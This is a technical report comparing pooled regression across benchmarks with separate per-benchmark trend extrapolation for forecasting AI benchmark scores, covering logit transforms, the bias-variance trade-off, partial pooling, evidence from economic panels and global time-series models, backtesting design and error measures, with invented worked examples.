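# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: pooled regression across models and benchmarks versus separate trend extrapolation

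## What is being forecast, and the two ways of doing it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. A model's benchmark score is the share of tasks it gets right. Developers often release new models, which mostly score higher than older ones, so researchers try to forecast the scores of unreleased models. There are two broad ways to do this. Per-benchmark extrapolation fits a curve or time-series model to one benchmark's past scores and extends it. Pooled regression fits one equation to many benchmarks and AI models at once, so that they share some or all of its parameters.

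### The score table and the frontier series

Both methods start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is a small invented example, with release dates given in years from model A's release.

| Model | Release date | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 50% | 25% | – |
| B | 0.5 | 75% | – | – |
| C | 1.0 | 50% | 10% | – |
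| D | 1.5 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| E | 2.0 | – | 75% | 25% |

A dash means nobody published a score. Benchmark Z did not exist when models A, B and C came out, and people had stopped running benchmark X by the time model E came out. Model C has low scores because it is a small, cheap model.

Real tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about 19% of the cells. Complete tables exist, but they cover few benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), for example,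 uses 57 model configurations that all have scores on the same nine benchmarks.

The missing scores also follow a pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that popular models on popular benchmarks are overrepresented among the filled cells. Age matters too, because old benchmarks lack scores for later models and new benchmarks lack scores for earlier ones. In the table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks that Krakauer compiled for *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the general-knowledge test MMLU has scores for 77% of the models, while the newer programming test SWE-bench Verified has scores for 21%. Each benchmark therefore covers a different period, and a slope estimated on an old benchmark describes different years from a slope estimated on a new one.

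The frontier series of a benchmark is the list of its record scores in order of model release date. In the invented table, the series are 50%, 75%, 90% for X; 25%, 50%, 75% for Y; and 10%, 25% for Z. Model C doesn't appear in them because it set no record.

### Why these are awkward data to forecast

Scores cannot pass 100%, and a rising straight line drawn through them eventually will. The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score:

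$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% have evenly spaced logits of −2.20, −1.10, 0, 1.10 and 2.20. A benchmark that climbs through these scores at regular intervals therefore follows an S-shaped curve in percentages and a straight line in logits. The transformation works poorly near the ends of the scale. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite logit, random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and a test with faulty answer keys has a maximum achievable score below 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, therefore rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the best achievable result as one. The correction can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers.

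Many standard time-series methods assume evenly spaced observations, but companies release models at irregular intervals, so most benchmark forecasts use the calendar date as an explanatory variable instead. Record scores also never fall, unless somebody corrects one, and a stall doesn't show up in the series because only a new record adds a point. If nobody had beaten 90% on X by year 3, its frontier series would still consist of the same three points with the same slope.

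The series are also short. Krakauer's frontier series for five well-known benchmarks have between 7 and 10 points each, from 2019 to 2025 data. A series stops growing once its benchmark saturates, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. *Balance of Benchmarks* gives an example from competition mathematics, in which two models each got at least 171 of 180 responses right and differed by one. Ho and colleagues put the time to saturation at one to two years for most recent benchmarks, and Epoch AI puts it at one to three.

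*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common saturation is. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable, and it was 0.7 or more for 29 of 60 text benchmarks. That count probably overstates saturation in the strict sense, because the index measures only how close together the leaders are. It would also be high if the top five models all scored about 30%. The paper calls this stagnation and notes that a new kind of model can end it, so a forecaster who mistook it for a ceiling would predict scores that are far too low.

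### Both fits on the invented table

The separate fit draws one straight line in logits for each benchmark *b*:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) = a_b + s_b \times \text{date}$$

Here $a_b$ is the benchmark's level at date zero, which reflects how easy it is, and $s_b$ is its rate of progress in logits per year. The pooled fit keeps a level for each benchmark but has a single slope for all of them:

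$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) = a_b + s \times \text{date}$$

With three benchmarks and eight records, the separate fit has six parameters to estimate and the pooled fit has four. Under ordinary least squares, the shared slope is a weighted average of the separate slopes. Each benchmark's weight is the sum of squared distances of its record dates from their mean, so a benchmark with many records over a long period gets a large weight and one with two recent records gets a very small one. The weights here are 1.17 for X, 2.17 for Y and 0.125 for Z, so Z's separate slope gets less than 4% of the total weight in the shared slope.

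The table below gives the slopes and the forecasts for year 3, one year after model E.

| Benchmark | Records | Own slope | Separate forecast | Shared slope | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1.41 | 99% | 1.19 | 98% |
| Y | 3 | 1.01 | 87% | 1.19 | 90% |
| Z | 2 | 2.20 | 75% | 1.19 | 46% |

The two methods give nearly the same forecasts for X and Y, but their forecasts for Z differ by 29 percentage points. The separate line for Z passes exactly through its two records, so it fits their noise as well, and it implies that scores on a benchmark like Z rise from 10% to 90% in two years. The shared slope implies that this rise takes about 3.7 years on every benchmark, including Z.

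Suppose model E had scored 20% on Z instead of 25%. Testing alone can produce a difference of that size. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, can shift a score by more than 5 points. With the lower score, the separate forecast for Z would fall from 75% to 56%, and the pooled forecast from 46% to 42%. The pooled forecast is much steadier, but it could still be wrong. Z may be improving faster than X and Y ever did, for instance because developers have started to train for that kind of task. In that case, the shared slope introduces an error that more data on X and Y will not correct.

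### Between the extremes

Partial pooling is a middle option that gives each benchmark its own slope but pulls it towards the group average, so Z's slope would fall between 1.19 and 2.20.

A two-step forecast first predicts a general measure of capability and then converts it into a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this for three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then uses the rating to predict the test score. Other forecasters use a latent capability, a single number per model that they infer from its scores on many benchmarks.

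A little algebra shows where this belongs. Say that capability rises by *g* per year, and that the logit of the score on benchmark *b* rises by $\alpha_b$ for each unit of capability. The slope over time is then

$$s_b = \alpha_b \times g$$

The benchmarks share *g*, but each has its own $\alpha_b$. Because $\alpha_b$ links scores to capability rather than dates, even a weak model like C helps to estimate it.

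Ho and colleagues, who use a latent capability, say in a footnote that it could be used to forecast individual benchmarks, especially those with few scores. They add that extending a benchmark's own data directly may be better when the benchmark depends on skills that a single number misses. These two options correspond to the two families of methods, but they offer them as advice, not as the result of a test.

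### What goes into the forecast

Release dates are public for every released model. A forecaster predicting scores for January of next year also knows the date already, but would first have to forecast any other input.

Scores on other benchmarks are also public, but they are incomplete and come from different sources. About half of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept come from a source other than the model's developer, and settings such as the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed vary between sources.

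Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the longest scientific history of any input, but outsiders mostly lack this figure for current frontier models. According to Epoch AI, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly published its computing capacity over time. That figure is the electrical power of its whole fleet, so it doesn't show how much compute any one model took to train. More is known about openly downloadable models, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates thousands of them to estimates of the compute used to train their base models. Even when compute is known, a relation fitted within one family of models misses improvements in method between families. *Forecasting Frontier Language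 Model Agent Capabilities* rejects direct forecasts from such a relation because they would be too low.

### The meanings of "pooled"

"Pooling" here means that benchmarks share parameters, as with the common slope above, or that AI models do, though related fields use the word differently. As an example of sharing across AI models, Ho and colleagues estimated how fast capability rises with the logarithm of training compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models, got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and applied the average to all models.

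*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) uses "pooled" to mean averaged over time. The study used 12 datasets of dated questions to test how well 19 existing models' results on older questions predict their results on newer ones. The latest year alone predicted the next year with about a third less error than the average of all past years. Because the study concerns fixed models facing new questions, this result has no bearing on whether benchmarks should share a slope, and it is not evidence against pooled regression as this report uses the term. *Balance of Benchmarks* uses "pooling" to mean combining several scores of one model, which is also not the sense used here.

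Econometricians define pooling more strictly. In *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024), a pooled forecast shares every parameter, including the level. For benchmarks, that would mean predicting the same score on X and Z at any given date, which is absurd for tests of different difficulty. *Forecasting with panel data* calls this report's pooled fit "fixed effects" and the separate fit "individual" estimation. Forecasters who work with large collections of time series use the terms "global" and "local" methods, as in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020). In that literature "pooled regression" often means an equation that predicts each value from the series' own previous values, with coefficients estimated across all the series, as in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020).

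### Two targets

"The score next year" can mean the score of a typical new model or the best score that any model has reached by then. The worked example used only record scores, so it forecast the best score. Putting model C back into the data for Y lowers the separate forecast for year 3 from 87% to 83% and makes it a forecast of a typical new model's score.

The record score and the typical model's score can also move differently. A maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so if twice as many companies release models, the record will probably go up even when the typical model is no better. A single odd result can also set the record. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of models with a given training compute stay at or below, which is close to the best attainable score but does not depend on one outlier. Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score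 across settings such as the amount of reasoning, which also shifts its data towards the best results. A method can forecast one of these targets well and another badly, so errors reported for different targets are not directly comparable.

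## Why pooling helps or hurts: the statistical argument

For a straight-line trend, simple formulas show how much noise a shared slope removes from a forecast and how much systematic error it can add, so one can calculate when sharing the slope makes the forecast more accurate.

### The error of an extended line

Suppose that the logit scores on benchmark *b* follow a straight line with slope $s_b$, and that each score departs from the line by an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These errors include real differences between models as well as noise in the testing. A forecaster fits a line by least squares to *n* scores and extends it to a later date $t^*$. If $\bar t$ is the mean date of the scores, $\bar y$ their mean logit and $\hat s_b$ the fitted slope, the forecast is

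$$\hat y(t^*) = \bar y + \hat s_b\,(t^* - \bar t)$$

The new score will have its own random error, with variance σ². The mean $\bar y$ has variance σ²/*n*. The fitted slope has variance σ²/*S*, where $S = \sum (t_i - \bar t)^2$ is the same sum of squared distances that sets a benchmark's weight in the shared slope. The forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance $t^* - \bar t$. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

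$$\text{separate fit:}\quad \sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{S}\right]$$

Now let the forecaster use a common slope instead, and assume for the moment that its value is known exactly. The last term disappears. But if the common slope differs from the benchmark's true slope by δ, the forecast will be off by $\delta(t^*-\bar t)$, and the expected squared error becomes

$$\text{pooled fit:}\quad \sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n}\right] + \delta^2 (t^*-\bar t)^2$$

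Statisticians call this exchange of variance for squared bias the bias-variance trade-off. Comparing the two expressions shows that pooling gives the lower expected squared error when

$$|\delta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt S}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the benchmark's own slope. The forecast date cancels because the distance to it scales the variance and the squared bias by the same factor. A longer horizon therefore makes the choice of method matter more but doesn't change which method is better.

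With five evenly spaced scores over one year and a forecast for six months after the last, *S* is 0.625 and the forecast date is one year from the mean date of the scores. The separate fit then has an expected squared error of 2.8σ² and the pooled fit has 1.2σ² + δ², so pooling has the lower expected error if |δ| is below about 1.26σ per year. With twenty scores over the same year, *S* rises to 1.84 and the limit falls to about 0.74σ per year.

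Suppose σ is 0.3 logits, or about 7 percentage points for a score near 50%. With five scores, the limit is then 0.38 logits per year. If the common slope is 1.19, as in the invented table, pooling improves the forecast for a benchmark whose true slope is 1.4 and worsens it for one whose true slope is 1.7.

The length of the period matters more than the number of scores. Five scores over half a year give a limit of 2.53σ, twice as high as five scores over a full year, because halving all the distances divides *S* by four. Even many scores from a new benchmark's first few months may therefore give only a rough estimate of its own slope.

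### When the assumptions fail

A forecaster has to estimate the common slope. Suppose the data are scores from ten benchmarks on the same five dates. If errors are independent across benchmarks, the estimate has a variance of 0.16σ², a tenth of the variance of a slope estimated from one benchmark. The limit on |δ| then falls only from 1.26σ to 1.2σ.

Independence between benchmarks is doubtful, though, because the same models are scored on every benchmark. An unusually good model will probably beat the trend on most of them. If a model's errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the shared slope is 0.88σ² and the limit drops to 0.85σ. Adding more benchmarks cannot bring that variance below 0.8σ². Pesaran and colleagues likewise note that pooled and Bayesian forecasts are optimal only if the series are independent or only weakly dependent.

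Errors within a frontier series are also likely to be correlated, because records never fall. If neighbouring errors in the five-score example have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further quarter of a year, the variance of the own slope rises from 1.6σ² to 1.92σ². However, the error of the score to be forecast is then also correlated with the latest errors, which have already tilted the separate line in the right direction. Six months ahead, this benefit more than offsets the higher variance, and the limit falls slightly, to 1.21σ. The benefit fades for distant forecasts, and the limit approaches 1.39σ.

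Pooling also pulls the shared slope toward those of slow-moving benchmarks if fast-moving ones tend to have shorter histories, which seems likely because they saturate sooner. Suppose one benchmark improves by 1 logit per year and another by 2, and both climb from 10% to 90% with the same number of evenly spaced scores. The slow one takes twice as long, so its *S* is four times as large, and the shared slope is 1.2 instead of the simple average of 1.5. More data of the same kind won't remove this difference. In the general theory of Pesaran and colleagues, a shared slope gives optimal forecasts only if the slopes are unrelated to the spread of the explanatory variable, which here is the date.

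This argument also assumes that the trend is stable. If progress speeds up or slows down, old scores become misleading, and the forecaster must decide how much history to use as well as how much to pool across models and benchmarks.

### Partial pooling

The rule for choosing between the two fits depends on δ, which the forecaster cannot observe. The gap between a benchmark's fitted slope and the group average is partly noise. In the invented table, benchmark Z has a fitted slope of 2.20, compared with a shared slope of 1.19. With σ at 0.3, the standard error of Z's slope is 0.85, so the gap of 1.01 is weak evidence that Z's true slope differs from the shared one.

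Partial pooling avoids an all-or-nothing decision. It treats the true slopes as draws from a distribution with standard deviation τ around a group average $\bar s$, and estimates each one as a weighted average:

$$\tilde s_b = w_b\,\hat s_b + (1-w_b)\,\bar s, \qquad w_b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/S_b}$$

Here $S_b$ is the value of *S* for benchmark *b*. The weight on the benchmark's own slope grows towards one as its data accumulate, and shrinks towards zero if the benchmarks hardly differ. Random-effects models rest on the same idea, and researchers have used them to forecast machine-learning records.

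The table below gives the expected squared error, in units of σ², for a forecast six months after the last score. These values hold when τ equals σ and the forecaster knows τ, σ and the group average.

| Scores | Weight on own slope | Separate | Pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 over half a year | 14% | 4.80 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| 5 over one year | 38% | 2.80 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 20 over one year | 65% | 1.59 | 2.05 | 1.40 |

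Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, but these errors are averages over benchmarks. A separate fit would still be more accurate for a benchmark with a very unusual slope, because partial pooling moves its estimate towards a group it doesn't resemble.

In practice, we have to estimate σ, τ and the average from the data, and τ is hard to estimate from a handful of benchmarks. Pesaran and colleagues use empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling with weights estimated from the data. They measure the differences between series by the raw spread of the separately fitted coefficients, without subtracting the part due to noise. With many benchmarks, each with five scores over one year, this method would give each benchmark's own slope a weight of about 62% instead of the ideal 38%. The expected error would be 1.96σ², which is higher than the ideal 1.82σ² but lower than with full pooling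 or separate trends.

A full Bayesian treatment instead starts from explicit prior assumptions about the spread. Pesaran and colleagues found in simulations that its accuracy was highly sensitive to those assumptions.

### Results from economic data

Economists have tested the trade-off on panels, which are collections of comparable series such as prices in many cities. Pesaran and colleagues derive a general version of the formulas above. The added error from estimating each series separately is inversely proportional to the length of the series, while the error from ignoring real differences remains however many series or observations there are. Separate estimation is therefore more accurate once the series are long enough, and their simulations give an idea of how long that is.

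Each simulated panel had 100 series, and each series depended on its own previous value and one other variable. The table gives the mean squared forecast error relative to separate estimation, so values below 1 mean that pooling forecast better. "Shared slopes" means the fit in which all series have the same slopes but each keeps its own level. The results are for explanatory variables one standard deviation from their means and unrelated to the differences in slopes.

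| Differences between slopes | Observations per series | Shared slopes | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| None | 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Moderate | 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Large | 20 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Large | 100 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

Sharing one slope is slightly better than empirical Bayes if the slopes are equal, and much worse if they differ a lot. Even with only 20 observations, large differences made the shared slope 39% worse than separate estimation. Short series alone therefore do not justify imposing one slope.

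The study's results on real data were similar. In forecasts of quarterly house prices for 362 US metropolitan areas, shared slopes reduced the average squared error by 6% and beat separate estimation in 59% of the areas. Empirical Bayes reduced the error by 10% and beat separate estimation in 94%. Separate estimation was the worst of the eight methods in 57% of the areas.

For 187 components of the US consumer price index, shared slopes reduced the average squared error by 12% and empirical Bayes reduced it by 11%. But shared slopes helped only 51% of the series, compared with 98% for empirical Bayes. On a standard significance test, shared slopes were better than separate estimation for 32 series and worse for 42, while empirical Bayes was better for 134 and worse for none. The average improvement from shared slopes must therefore have come from large gains on some of the series. Similarly,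 sharing slopes across AI benchmarks could lower the average error but still make the forecast for a particular benchmark worse.

A simpler compromise is to average the forecasts themselves. A weighted combination of the separate and shared-slope forecasts reduced the house-price error by 6% and beat separate estimation in 92% of the areas. Combinations with equal weights also did quite well, so they are a useful option when there are too few series to estimate the weights.

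Benchmark series are shorter than the series in these panels, which favours pooling. The house-price and inflation models used 60 observations per series at a time, while a frontier series may have fewer than 10. Pooling also has an advantage because benchmark forecasts are for dates later than the data. On house prices, shared slopes did 19% worse than separate estimation when the explanatory variables were near their means, where errors in the slopes have little effect. A benchmark forecast date is never near the mean date, and in the five-score example it lies 2.8 standard deviations away. However, the small number of benchmarks weakens the case for pooling, because ten or twenty benchmarks provide far less information about the group than hundreds of cities do.

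### How one model can fit unlike series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that one kind of model can pool series without similar slopes, although the calculations so far, which use a different kind, suggest that pooling needs them. They compare global methods, which fit one forecasting function to all series, with local methods, which fit one to each, using the series' own past as the input in both cases. They show that for any collection of local forecasts, some single global function produces exactly the same forecasts.

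The proof uses a lookup table. A finite set contains finitely many different series, so one function can assign each of them the forecast the local method would have made. Identical series cause no conflict, because the local method gives them the same forecast.

Straight lines show how this works with an ordinary equation. For evenly spaced observations without noise, every line satisfies

$$y_t = 2y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$$

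whatever its slope. This is an autoregression, an equation that predicts each value from earlier ones, and its two coefficients fit a fast benchmark as well as a slow one because the slope is implicit in the last two scores. With noise, however, the forecast has an error variance of 6σ², exactly that of a line drawn through two points and extended by one step. Using the last five scores can bring this down to 2.1σ², the value for a fitted line. So a global model can do without similar slopes, but if it reads each slope from the series' own past, the noise in that slope comes back. It can also do better. For series of equal length and spacing, the partially pooled forecast is itself a weighted sum of past scores plus a constant, so a global autoregression with enough past values could learn it.

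The theorem applies only to functions that use the whole observed series. A model that uses only the last few values must give the same forecast to two series that share those values but differ earlier, which is why global models need a longer memory than local ones. The theorem also doesn't hold if the input is some other variable. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of ice-cream and umbrella sales, which are different functions of temperature, so no single function of temperature can predict both. The theorem therefore doesn't support forecasts that use the calendar date as their input and impose one slope on all benchmarks.

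Nor does the existence of a good global function mean that a forecaster will find it. For this, Montero-Manso and Hyndman derive a bound on how much worse a method may do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Let there be *K* independent series with *N* effective observations each, and let errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *q*, the average error on new data exceeds the average error on the fitted data by less than

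$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln C + \ln(2/q)}{2NK}}$$

where *C* is the number of candidate functions. A local method that picks one of three functions for each series has $C = 3^K$ combinations to choose from. For ten series that is 59,049, so a global method could choose among 59,049 functions and have the same guarantee. This is the argument for making global models complex: the complexity of the local approach grows with every added series, and a global model can use the same total.

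With ten benchmarks and eight observations each, the bound for those 59,049 candidates is 0.30 at 95% probability, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. With 10,000 series it would be 0.01. The guarantee is almost useless for a small set of benchmarks, and it is weaker still because their scores are not independent. It also applies only to the average over all series. For a single series, the local method has the better bound if both methods use the same set of candidate functions.

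The same paper's experiments confirm that complexity matters. On 617 monthly business and economic series, a global linear autoregression (one model fitted to all the series together) with 25 past values beat standard methods fitted to each series separately. On all 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, which range from hourly to yearly data, the shortest series limited the models to 12 past values. The global linear model had a scaled error of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, fitted to each series separately. A global neural network had an error of 0.81, which fell to 0.76 when it was also given descriptive features of each series.

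In another experiment, the researchers split the M4 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each. This beat both a single linear model and the local methods. Since the groups were random, the gain came from the extra parameters, not from grouping similar series. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) also fits models to groups of series, but chooses the groups by similarity. Benchmark forecasters can make little use of these remedies, because a series with eight records doesn't have 12 past values, let alone 25, and dividing twenty benchmarks into groups leaves only a few in each.

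### A direct test on ordinary time series

In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) compared pooled and separate linear autoregressions on six collections of time series, none of which contained benchmark scores. A pooled autoregression with *p* past values has only *p* + 1 parameters, however many series it is fitted to (*Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"*, 2023).

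The table gives the mean symmetric percentage error, where each error is divided by the average size of the forecast and the actual value, with an adjustment for collections that contain zeros. Lower values are better. The penalized models shrink large coefficients towards zero, which reduces overfitting.

| Collection | Pooled | Separate | Pooled, with penalty | Separate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
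| CIF 2016 (banking and artificial series) | 12.89 | 14.34 | 12.89 | 11.61 |
| Wikipedia page visits | 47.47 | 56.75 | 47.46 | 54.61 |
| M3 competition | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.38 | 14.72 |
| NN5 (cash withdrawals) | 22.41 | 22.63 | 22.41 | 22.67 |
| Tourism | 21.10 | 20.71 | 21.10 | 21.13 |
| M4 competition | 13.75 | 13.46 | 13.75 | 13.65 |

Without a penalty, pooling gives a lower error on four collections and a higher error on two. The only large difference is on Wikipedia visits, where pooling cuts the error by about a sixth. On CIF 2016, the penalty reduces the error of the separate models from 14.34 to 11.61, which is lower than the pooled model's error. The separate models had evidently been overfitting there, and penalizing each series' own coefficients fixed this without any information from other series. A comparison can therefore overstate the value of pooling if only the pooled method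 is protected against overfitting.

These figures are for models with long memories. With memory limited to ten past values, the pooled error on Wikipedia visits rose from 47 to 122 and the separate error from 57 to 75, which fits the argument that pooled models need more memory. Even with the longer memory, the pooled regression beat both of the study's standard separate methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, only on the Wikipedia data.

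## How forecasting methods are compared

The formulas in the last section depend on quantities that nobody knows for AI benchmarks, such as how much the benchmarks' true slopes differ. To find out which method is more accurate in practice, researchers have to use each one to predict scores they left out of the fit.

### Backtesting

In a backtest, the researcher picks a cutoff date, hides everything published after it, fits each method to the rest and predicts the hidden scores. The researcher then compares the predictions with the actual scores, moves the cutoff forward and repeats the procedure.

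The invented table from the first section is large enough for a small backtest, with the first cutoff just after model C and the second just after model D. The minimum standard is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest record will not change.

| Cutoff | Score to predict | Separate | Pooled | Persistence | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After C | D on X | 96% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
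| After C | D on Y | none | 90% | 25% | 50% |
| After D | E on Y | 59% | 69% | 50% | 75% |
| After D | E on Z | none | 16% | 10% | 25% |

These numbers are not evidence about real benchmarks, but they illustrate two practical problems. First, the pooled forecast on Y is worse than persistence at the first cutoff and the best of the three at the second, so a test with only one cutoff could have made pooling look either better or worse than persistence. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that errors from a single cutoff may reflect patterns peculiar to one period. Second, the separate method has no forecast in two of the four rows, because one record is not enough to fit a trend. Dropping those rows removes the cases in which pooling matters most, but keeping them requires a substitute forecast, such as persistence, which then partly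 determines the result.

The example uses an expanding window, so each fit uses all the data up to its cutoff. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest data as it moves. That can help after a change in trend, but it leaves few records to fit when a series has only eight. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) notes that most practitioners prefer expanding windows for short series.

The test period should also be as long as the horizon of the real forecast, as *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends. Some of the test periods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* lasted only two months, so its backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The backtest also measured the error of the complete forecasts only on models that set records. This kind of backtest can't detect the error of a method that predicts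 steady progress during a stall, because no model sets a record during a stall.

### Why random splits don't test forecasting

Machine-learning researchers often test a method by hiding a random part of the data. With benchmark scores, this lets the method use models released after the one it predicts. For example, if we hide model D's score on Y, we can estimate it at 63% from a line through models A and E, without having to guess whether progress will continue. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir describe this as a shift from forecasting to filling in missing values.

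A random split also hides the difference between separate and pooled fits, which is mainly in how they extend a trend. An error in the slope has no effect at the middle of the period, so both fits have the same expected squared error for a new score there.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend random splits for some short series, if the series behave the same way throughout and the model's errors are uncorrelated. Benchmark scores keep rising, so they don't meet the first condition unless the researcher removes the trend, which is what is being forecast. Keeping the data in time order is safer, but every backtest will still understate the error if a structural break, a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, comes only after the data end.

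### Predicting a missing score is an easier task

Model E has no score on benchmark X. It beat model D by 1.10 logits on both Y and Z, and if it beat D by the same margin on X, it would score about 96%. This estimate requires no assumption about the rate of progress, because we can infer E's capability from its scores on Y and Z.

A forecaster working before E's release has to predict its capability as well. Let $\alpha_b$ again be the rise in the logit score on benchmark *b* per unit of capability *c*, and suppose that each model also departs from this relation by a random amount $e_b$. If the relation is known and the two sources of error are independent, the forecast's error variance is

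$$\alpha_b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat c - c) + \mathrm{Var}(e_b)$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted capability. For a released model with many other scores, the first term is small. For a model due next year, it may be the larger of the two. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, the departures have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and the capability forecast has one of 0.6, the typical error is 0.67 logits for the unreleased model and little more than 0.3 for the released one.

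Hiding random cells of the score table is a reasonable way to test predictions of missing scores, but it doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports both the error in converting a model's known rating into a benchmark score and the error of the full prediction from release date to score. Only the second is a forecasting error, and the difference between the two doesn't show how much error predicting the rating adds, because the first covers all models and the second covers only record-setting ones.

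### Measures of error

Let $e_i$ be the actual score minus the predicted score for the *i*-th of *n* forecasts. The two most common summaries are the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2} \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_i|$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does. Either measure can use percentage points or logits, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two benchmark scores turn out to be 50% and 97%. Method P predicted 60% and 96%, and method S predicted 52% and 91%. S has the lower MAE in percentage points (4 versus 5.5), but P has the lower MAE in logits (0.35 versus 0.62).

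| Measure | Method P | Method S |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, percentage points | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| MAE, percentage points | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| RMSE, logits | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| MAE, logits | 0.35 | 0.62 |

S has the lower error in percentage points because its largest miss is 6 points, compared with 10 for P. P has the lower error in logits because the true failure rate was 3% and P predicted 4%, while S's predicted score of 91% implies 9%. Percentage points are better for estimating how many tasks a model will complete, and logits or failure rates are better for judging how reliable it will be.

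Measuring errors in logits or in percentage points may also favour one method. A curve fitted by least squares to logits minimises errors in logits, and one fitted to percentages minimises errors in percentage points. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise a similar practice in machine learning, where some researchers train only their own method on the measure used to compare methods.

The best forecast under RMSE can also differ from the best forecast under MAE. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that next year's record score will be 90% and a 40% chance that it will stay at 60%. Forecasting the mean, 78%, minimizes the expected squared error, while forecasting the median, 90%, minimizes the expected absolute error.

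An RMSE of 5 points may be good or bad, depending on how fast scores are moving. Skill against persistence puts it in proportion:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{\mathrm{RMSE\ of\ persistence}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one only as accurate as persistence has a skill of 0. If the latest records in the example were 40% and 90%, persistence would have an RMSE of 8.6 points, giving S a skill of 0.48 and P 0.18. In logits, S's skill would be 0.13 and P's 0.62. Persistence is easy to beat on a benchmark whose scores rise quickly, so positive skill there is weak evidence of a good forecast. A straight line in logits is harder to beat.

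Scaled error divides each error by the average absolute change between successive values in the data used for fitting. The mean of its absolute value is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Benchmark X's records are 50%, 75% and 90%, so the average change is 20 points, and a 5-point error is a scaled error of 0.25. Scaled error works badly near saturation. The next record on X can be at most 10 points higher, so even persistence can't have a scaled error above 0.5. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the opposite problem for distant forecasts, which can have scaled errors far above 1 because the divisor reflects changes over a single step.

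Forecasts given as ranges are also judged by interval coverage, the share of actual scores that fall inside the predicted intervals. It should be about 80% for 80% intervals. Coverage doesn't reward precision, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score. Interval scores therefore penalize width, and add a further penalty when the actual score falls outside the interval. Measuring coverage reliably also takes many forecasts. With ten independent forecasts, intervals with a true coverage of 80% would contain six or fewer of the scores about 12% of the time. Intervals that are much too narrow, with a true coverage of 60%, would contain eight or more about 17% of the time.

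### How later information leaks in

A backtest is realistic only if each forecast uses information that was available at the cutoff. Hiding later benchmark scores doesn't guarantee this.

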